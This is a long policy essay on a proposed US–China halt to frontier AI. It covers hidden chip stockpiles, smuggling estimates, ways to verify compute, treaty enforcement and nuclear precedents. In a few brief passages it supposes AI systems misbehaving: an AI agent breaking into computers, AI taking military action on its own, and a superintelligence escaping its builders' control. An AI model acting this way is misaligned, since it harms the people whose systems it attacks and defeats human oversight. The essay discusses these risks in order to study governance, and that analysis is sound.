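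In one branch of the scenario, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research has about 100 million, or 200 times as many. The project thinks a covert effort like this would have roughly a 10 percent chance of producing AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It sees about a 50 percent chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then, so it worries much more about an open breakdown than about secret cheating.

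One reader didn't understand why a covert project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence if the pause begins when leading companies are only about a year away from it. The plan's designers answered that AI progress depends heavily on compute, and a secret project would have very little. They would also try to get most legal progress from larger training runs rather than better methods, because a secret project could copy the methods but not the runs.

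This answer depends on the assumption that research needs many chips. Barnett's finding that half of the improvements he studied needed very little compute suggests that a covert team might move faster than the model predicts. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements helped mainly in very large training runs, which is more favourable to the model.

The designers admit substantial uncertainty. Their intuitions about covert projects differed while they were writing the plan, and they have invited outsiders to improve the analysis. The 98.5 percent figure is best treated as an informed guess, because no government has ever tried to find all the AI chips in a rival's territory.

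### What the missing chips could do

The H100's marketed performance, as given in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, works out at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training used 40 percent of this speed, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would perform

10^5 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

They would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The table compares this stockpile with two larger ones, assuming a world stock of 20 million.

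| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock at end of 2025 | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 300,000 (the missing 1.5%) | 1.5% | 10 days | 2.3 hours |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's smuggling estimate) | 3.3% | 4.4 days | 1 hour |

A project with the smallest of these stockpiles could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days, leaving eleven months of the year for experiments. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could achieve the same result in about a day.

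A hidden data centre would still face practical limits. 100,000 H100-equivalents would need around 70 megawatts at the average power use of the world's AI chips. The chips would also age, and under a strict agreement the project would have no legal way to replace them. These limits would give inspectors more time to find the site, but a project that needed only one successful run might finish within weeks.

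### Following new chips

New chips should be easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, register the buyers, and check that each shipment arrived. Plan A would also require owners to get permission before reselling. *Introducing Plan A* calls it easy to control the supply of new chips. That is plausible at the factories but less so once buyers have the chips, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

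Chips could also help by reporting where they are. A trusted server could send a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, then time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres. This could show that a chip hadn't crossed an ocean, but not which building it was in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that honest owners could use such location reports to prove that their chips hadn't gone to a forbidden buyer. In May, CNAS (2026) recommended location checks to stop buyers from diverting scarce chips.

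Location checks depend on the chip's security, and many older chips might need replacing before both sides trusted them. A chip that stops responding may have broken or been moved, and inspectors would have to visit in either case.

China's own chip factories are another gap in monitoring. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that China could produce only 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. That small output could matter a great deal if everyone else stopped making chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

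### The test from export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can keep AI chips from people who want them. Officials tightened the 2022 controls in 2023, and in April 2025 they began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China had legally imported before April 2025. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

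The team reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many sellers there were in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

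Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly because investigators catch about that share of tax evasion, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two other estimates give totals similar to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is weaker evidence because all three draw on work by CNAS. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model.

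Megaspeed and one other case make up almost 90 percent of the documented total. In the other case, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. By contrast, one case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s.

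These prosecutions show that governments can discover large schemes, but often only after the chips have gone. In the Supermicro case, the public charges came long after the government decided to hold shipments to the suspected buyer. A prosecutor can work slowly because evidence about one shipment often reveals earlier ones, but an inspector trying to prevent a month-long training run has to act quickly.

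### Looser sales, stricter checks

The Trump administration added customer checks in January 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must verify who their customers are, much as banks do, and show that those customers verify their own customers. They must also certify that the chips are physically secure, and they must have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. The rules came too late to affect Epoch AI's estimate, which ends in December 2025.

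The checks were part of a policy that let American companies sell more AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, which is older than its Blackwell chips. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, though they would pay roughly 50 percent more for the same training performance and up to five times as much for inference. Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip that matches the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Large legal sales could therefore help Chinese developers more than smuggling has.

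However, permission to sell does not guarantee sales. When the United States allowed H20 exports again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. The newer policy's effect on legal shipments is also uncertain.

### How much the controls slowed China

Export controls are only part of the reason Chinese developers are short of compute. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, also blames a lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without the controls, American companies would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese ones.

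The shortage hasn't kept Chinese developers far behind. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, would match Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Nobody can say how much smaller the gap would have been without the controls. They may have delayed Chinese developers by several months, or more chips might have made little difference to companies that could also copy published methods.

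Anthropic thinks the controls work better than China's progress suggests. It has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities through distillation, which chip limits don't prevent. But Anthropic competes with those developers and has campaigned for tighter controls, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. Copying may well account for some of the progress, but an estimate of how much should come from someone other than Anthropic.

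### Why a global regime would be different

Selling the banned chips is currently legal inside China, which gives smugglers a large advantage that an international agreement would remove. Chinese officials have no reason to look for the chips, and American officials can't go in and search. Chinese companies can also generally rent computing power abroad without breaking American rules. If China joined an agreement, its police could close the market and foreign inspectors could visit its data centres. Ordinary smuggling would then probably fall a great deal.

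But an agreement would also have to achieve much more than export controls do. Export controls can be useful even if Chinese developers get a third of their computing power from smugglers, because the other American restrictions still leave them with fewer chips than they want. A strict cap might fail if a government hid 1 percent of the world's chips. The cheat would also probably be a state, which can protect a secret project from its own police. And a hidden chip would be more useful to a developer if everyone else had stopped training.

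Smuggling figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips would escape a treaty. But they show that governments cannot track chips through sales rules alone, and that estimates of the number of missing chips can differ more than fivefold even after long investigations.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Even if inspectors knew where a chip was, they would still have to find out whether it was being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check.

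| Approach | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A record of the work the chip did | Unsolved security problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the owner didn't declare | Estimates of normal power use aren't yet good enough |
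| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that employees know about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Almost any kind of breach | Other countries may not believe the evidence |

One way to check what a company has trained would be to have it keep a record of its training code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors would choose some steps at random and repeat them on computers they trusted. If the results matched, the company had probably described the work honestly. *Article VII* of the draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction risk, lists this method together with cameras and resident inspectors.

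Repeating declared work can't reveal work that the company left out. To find that, inspectors would estimate the total amount of computing from power use and other measurements, then check that the declared work accounted for all of it. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the measurements are accurate to within 5 percent, undeclared work equal to the output of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would take more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than six days to reach 10^24. The measurements could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a loose cap of 10^26 FLOP but not accurate enough for a strict cap of 10^24.

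An easier option would be to physically prevent large training runs. Chips in a big training run exchange far more data than chips that each answer customers' questions (inference), so hardware that limits how many chips can work together would hinder training more than inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* includes such a limit as an option. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that would convert existing data centres to inference only. Neither measure would do much to stop forbidden uses of a finished model.

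Using several checks together would help. If three independent checks each had a 50 percent chance of catching a breach, only one breach in eight would escape all three. But the checks might not be independent, because a government that controlled the building, the power supply and the staff could interfere with all of them at once.

Governments would also worry that a rival's inspectors might steal models or military secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest equipment that both sides have vetted and that analyses sensitive data without revealing it. If the equipment could shut chips down, they would require several parties to approve any action.

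### How ready the technology is

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress on them. The work published since then consists largely of designs and components. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres, but it is a working draft, and its writer asks experts to point out mistakes.

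*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for a team of independent attackers who would try to defeat new verification systems and publish their results, including failures. This would be more useful than another design. No pair of rival governments has tried a full system in each other's data centres, so claims about reliability are untested in the setting that matters most.

Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations building the technology for Plan A, thinks it would take one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes workable approaches and argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and safer to check. If these estimates are right, money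 would be a smaller obstacle than finding equipment that both governments trust.

### Noticing forbidden research

A ban on research, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would be much harder to check than a limit on large training runs, which use a lot of electricity and thousands of chips. Work on a new algorithm may begin with a few people and one ordinary server, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

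Those methods work best against large projects. Suppose each participant in a secret project has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 100 people would have an 87 percent chance of being exposed within the year, while one with five people would have less than a 10 percent chance. Governments could lower both figures by choosing loyal people and threatening anyone who talked.

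Inspectors might also notice that a model had improved more than its training compute could explain, but this evidence would often be ambiguous. One reader of Plan A imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a harmless-looking method for making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter, although the usual tests don't show it. American regulators then have to decide whether the company broke the rules, and they have many other complaints to review at the same time.

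The AI Futures Project hopes that better lie detectors will eventually help expose secret work. Baker and colleagues say that improved lie detection might make interviews more useful, but warn that governments could abuse it. Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag some honest people. If it did so for one honest researcher in a hundred, it would wrongly flag about 50 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and about 700 people if everyone who attends the top AI conferences were tested.

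## Whether states would join, and what would be done to violators

If inspectors found a hidden data centre training a forbidden model, someone would still have to make its owner stop. A government that had never signed the agreement would have broken no promise, and other governments would have to either tolerate the training or force it to stop.

Light rules and one-country bans avoid that choice, but they leave foreign developers free to continue. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those developers, if the two rivals could settle what each would keep.

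### What a national halt would gain

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates are based on 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

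More recent estimates of the American lead are similar or a little longer, so six months still looks about right, or slightly low. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of Plan A, puts the lead at "perhaps an 8-month lead" in 2026, and its writer isn't sure whether it will grow or shrink. Astral Codex Ten's forecast that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, would match Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months implies a similar gap. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and they compare released models, which may not be the companies' best.

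However, if the leader stops, dangerous AI can be delayed by longer than the time a rival needs to catch up. Suppose American companies are three years away from building a dangerous system and Chinese companies are eight months behind them. If the Americans stop and the Chinese continue at the American speed, the system arrives eight months late. If the Chinese progress at only 70 percent of that speed, they need about 5.2 years, and the delay is more than two years.

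Chinese companies might well slow down, because they have fewer chips and would no longer have new American models to copy. They might instead speed up if American researchers and investors moved to China, as Leicht fears. Either way, the first dangerous system would probably be Chinese, which is why few American politicians would accept even a two-year delay on these terms.

There is less evidence for the second estimate. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could match today's best models in about four years at threefold improvement a year, or two years at tenfold. It could do so sooner by starting from an open-weight model. But if the United States and China both stopped, they could keep chips from everyone else. A couple of years is plausible for a country that already has large data centres, but probably too short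 for one that would have to build them without suppliers.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join once the two powers agree. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, and holdouts might face sanctions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks advocates underrate how hard those states would bargain. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have some control over the chip supply, and would want security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits in return. Taiwan would be especially hard to satisfy. China claims the island, and its chip factories give other countries a reason to protect it. Krueger's plan to close the factories would remove that reason, as well as the revenue they bring in.

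### The bargaining problem

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that the American and Chinese governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still fail to agree on who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, who inspects sites linked to the armed forces, and how to divide the gains afterwards. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. He thinks these terms are the most likely to attract Beijing and the most likely to make Washington refuse. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

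A model, again only an illustration, shows how this can block a deal. Suppose the winner of an AI race gets everything at stake, valued at 1. American officials think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, and Chinese officials give themselves 50 percent. Each government wants a deal worth at least what it expects from racing, which is 0.7 for the United States and 0.5 for China. These add up to 1.2, so no division of the stakes can satisfy both.

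Now suppose both come to believe that a race would destroy everything with probability d. Each then expects less from racing, and a deal becomes possible when

1.2 × (1 − d) ≤ 1,

which means d must be at least one sixth, or about 17 percent. The 10 percent risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable would not be enough for these two governments. If their estimates of winning added up to 100 percent, any risk at all would make a deal possible. Convincing leaders that AI is dangerous therefore helps, and so does convincing them that they might lose. Better inspections do neither, although no deal would last without them.

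Plan A expects China to want a deal because the American lead in chips and models would grow. The critic of Plan A doubts that Chinese leaders see it that way. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots, drones and much else, and its leaders may not believe that a few months' lead in AI could outweigh all of it. The AI Futures Project replied that its argument would be much weaker if China didn't realise that a small gap could be fatal, or if China caught up. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does. Because the side that is ahead usually wants a deal less, the best time to negotiate may be when neither government is confident of winning.

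Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. China's recent chip purchases are consistent with this. The United States now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

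Each government also has reason to doubt the other's promises. A president who wanted Plan A would need Congress for laws and money, and the Senate's consent for a formal treaty, and the next president might still abandon the plan. In China, the Communist Party could exempt its own projects without telling anyone. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Party would make sure that Chinese developers didn't obey it. It compares this to how Germany treated the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union treated nuclear arms control. NIPP thinks China would gain from any agreement that slowed everyone else, because China is behind in models and chips.

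This is a good objection to a treaty that relies on each government to police itself. It is weaker against one that puts foreign inspectors in data centres, but then the two governments must agree on where the inspectors may go. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete nuclear test ban centred on the number of inspections allowed each year. The Soviet Union offered no more than three and the United States wanted at least seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

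*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, would allow 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. A council of 15 states would approve them by majority vote, with no vetoes. Neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese army seems at all likely to accept that. MIRI's later agreement gives the United States and China much more control, which makes it easier for them to sign but also lets either one block a decision.

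### Holding each other's chips hostage

If the deal broke down, Plan A would let each government destroy the other's AI computing power. Its designers call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Friedman, Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival. If one government broke the deal, the other would destroy its chips and then lose its own in retaliation, so neither could expect to come out ahead.

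Friedman thinks this could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can hide some of its missiles and fire back after an attack. A data centre in a foreign country is a valuable target that its owner can't hide or move. In a false alarm, each government would be tempted to strike before it lost the chance. Canada and Mongolia might also object to hosting these data centres.

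The critic of Plan A points out that radar can show whether a rival has launched its missiles, but nothing comparable can detect a dangerous advance in AI. Governments would have to rely on experts, who notoriously disagree. Governments might also destroy the chips for other reasons. If the American economy came to depend on AI more than China's did, China could gain by destroying everyone's computing power. Chinese leaders might worry about what an unstable American president would do.

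In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, so the president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and yell at each other until Xi agrees. The critic asked whether the plan is to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. The AI Futures Project answered that it would welcome a better procedure, and that open research plus mutual vulnerability would still be significantly better than having neither.

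The two governments have no good procedure for AI disputes today, but neither can currently wreck the other's economy by destroying its data centres without attacking its territory. A threat to destroy chips is more believable than a nuclear threat because it would kill far fewer people. For the same reason, a government might carry it out in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

### Where the talks stand

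The real negotiations are much less ambitious. The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other.

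Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. Domestic reporting laws, the most modest kind of light regulation, would therefore help here too. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship can bear at present. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

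In early November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. The incident channel was still unfinished, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the two sides were to settle its details in the following days.

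Trump's and Xi's public positions remain far apart. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations. He may have meant national regulations.

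Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to its foreign ministry, cited in Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Semafor reports that China is also hurrying to set up a global organisation for AI cooperation.

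This makes China sound more willing than the United States to accept international rules, but the rules it favors differ from those that advocates of strict limits want. Xi promotes open-source AI and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia and India. Plan A, by contrast, would ban new open-weight models.

The chip dispute continued throughout the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on exports of AI processors to several countries. It also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which American rules had generally allowed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes Trump and Xi holding hands and briefly hugging, but reports no settlement on chips. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

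None of these agreements limits a training run or the number of chips anyone may own, but the incident channel resembles the early stages that Scher and colleagues propose, in which the two powers warn each other before they accept any limits. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argued for a much faster détente built on AI arms control, though he saw little sign of one. Friedman also favours starting with warnings and crisis hotlines, followed by limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. This gradual approach is easier to imagine, but AI development might outpace it.

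### From export bans to force

If an international limit came into force, the first measure against outsiders would be to deny them chips. Under the *Tentative Draft*, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Denying chips would work best against countries that have no chip industry and few data centres. It would have little effect on China if China stayed out, and no effect on chips a country already had.

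The steps against a suspected member would be slower. Another member would raise its concern, and the suspect would have five days to explain itself. If the answer wasn't good enough, the council could vote for an inspection, and the suspect would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the inspectors found a violation, the council could demand extra monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

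All this would take about a week even if nobody stalled. As calculated earlier, 100,000 hidden H100s would need about a month to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors might arrive in time to stop it. But the same chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in seven hours, before inspectors could get there.

Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", allows any member to act if there is credible evidence that a state or group is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy them with military force.

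The draft requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, and members must avoid harming civilians where practical. They may not seize territory or overthrow a government. The attacker has to announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each attack afterwards and can punish members that abuse the power to attack.

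Under these limits, a single state decides whether the evidence is credible, and the council judges it only after the attack. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a fairly small violation could give a hostile neighbour an excuse to attack. States outside the treaty would have made no promise not to retaliate. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

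A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would still be open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms prevent a state from using its membership to build up an AI industry and then leaving, but they also give a cautious government a good reason not to sign.

### When cheating pays

Whether such penalties would deter anyone depends on what a cheat could gain. In a simple illustration, let p be the chance that other states detect a violation, G the gain if they don't, and S the penalty if they do. Cheating pays when

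(1 − p)G > pS.

To deter it, the penalty must be larger than G(1 − p)/p. The table gives that penalty for three possible gains.

| Gain from cheating | Penalty needed at 50% detection | At 90% detection | At 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $101 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 trillion | $11 trillion | $1 trillion |

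After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, one of the harshest financial sanctions in history, but Russia continued the war. A penalty of that size would easily deter a government that hoped to gain $100 billion, even if the chance of detection were only 50 percent. To deter a government that hoped to gain $10 trillion, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97 percent, and for a gain of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, it would have to exceed 99.7 percent.

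The condition assumes that detection ends the project, which is generous. Let q be the chance that other states manage to stop the project once they have detected it. Cheating then pays when

(1 − pq)G > pS.

Sanctions punish a state that cheats but may not stop the cheating, in which case q is close to zero. The state then gains by cheating whenever G is larger than S, even if detection is certain. A government that built an obedient superintelligence might also become powerful enough to ignore the sanctions. For these reasons, people who take superintelligence seriously discuss sabotage and air strikes, which raise q.

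G also depends on what leaders believe. If they think a superintelligence would probably kill them along with everyone else, they have nothing to gain from building one, and no penalty is needed. Leaders who accept MIRI's view of the danger would therefore be less likely to violate the agreement than leaders who think the danger is exaggerated or trust their own scientists to control a superintelligence. Many violations would also be less ambitious. A government that secretly trained a somewhat better hacking model would gain far less than $10 trillion, and ordinary sanctions might well deter it.

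### Air strikes and sabotage

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for force in an essay for Time in March 2023. He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a limit on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later said he wasn't proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first.

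His conclusion follows if a large enough training run would almost certainly kill everyone, because even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who thought a particular run had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction would have to compare that with the chance that the strike itself started a war. That chance might be low for a strike on a small country without nuclear weapons, but it could easily be higher than 1 percent for a strike on China or the United States.

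Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in 2025 that sabotage could deter a race without any treaty. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state seemed about to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would have reason to stop it, because it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use the system against them. Rivals could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training. If that failed, they could attack its power supply and finally bomb its data centres. A state that expected this response would have much less reason to seek dominance.

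MAIM raises q without requiring a signed agreement, which is an advantage while Washington and Beijing can agree on so little. But it depends on rivals recognising a dangerous project in time. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, questions the common assumption that great powers will know how far their competitors have got. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised Americans in 1957, as DeepSeek's cheap and capable models did more recently. The first Soviet nuclear test was much easier to detect because American and British aircraft could collect radioactive particles from the air, but an AI breakthrough leaves no comparable trace. A government might therefore wait for proof and act too late, or act on suspicion and bomb a harmless data centre.

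Sabotage also only delays a project. A developer can store copies of its weights and code in many places, so destroying a data centre might set it back by months, and the developer would probably build the next one underground. A threat to attack a nuclear power may also not be believable. If American companies doubted that China would bomb a data centre in Texas, the threat wouldn't slow them down. Companies in both countries kept training more capable models in 2026, so any fear of sabotage has not stopped them. Supporters of MAIM could answer that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack.

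### What arms control suggests

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the most encouraging precedent for strict limits. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do, and 191 states have joined the treaty. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons and promised the rest help with nuclear energy. An AI agreement could offer its members access to existing models, but the two leading countries would also have to agree to stop frontier development.

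India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea signed and left. The treaty can still count as a success because a few more nuclear states haven't ended civilisation. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single exception would make an AI treaty fail. Koonin adds that the nuclear treaty succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up the pressure on particular states. He also thinks countries comply with agreements only when it requires little sacrifice, and he compares this to climate agreements, whose members have repeatedly missed or revised their targets.

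North Korea shows that detection isn't enough. In 1992, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. Diplomats negotiated a freeze in 1994, but it collapsed eight years later. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so other governments had 14 years of warning and still failed to prevent it. North Korea could have answered an attack by shelling Seoul. Severe sanctions since the test have made the country poorer, but its rulers evidently value the bomb more than the money, so G is large and S is inadequate.

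Other governments tried almost every step on the ladder against Iran. A computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, which lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran went on to enrich uranium close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times, Trump was still telling Xi that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon". Sabotage, sanctions and force may together have delayed an Iranian bomb by many years. A delay that long would be very valuable in AI if people used it well, but these measures were taken against a country that had no nuclear weapons to strike back with.

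The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, which had no inspections, and then greatly expanded its work on them, using civilian laboratories as cover. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale became clear to Western governments only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

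This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. The earlier illustration gave each member of a secret project a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and the Soviet record suggests that this is far too high for a police state. A covert AI project could also employ far fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

Koonin ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect, biological weapons as harder and AI as the hardest. That ranking is fair for AI research and for running a finished model, but a frontier data centre is easier to find than a Soviet anthrax laboratory was. An AI treaty could also include the inspections that the biological weapons treaty lacked, and chips come from fewer suppliers than uranium does.

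But nuclear inspectors have the advantage of a stable threshold. For decades they have treated 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The number of chips that AI inspectors had to worry about would keep falling as AI methods improved. Governments would have to keep renegotiating the limits, and each time a state that had grown more confident of winning could refuse.
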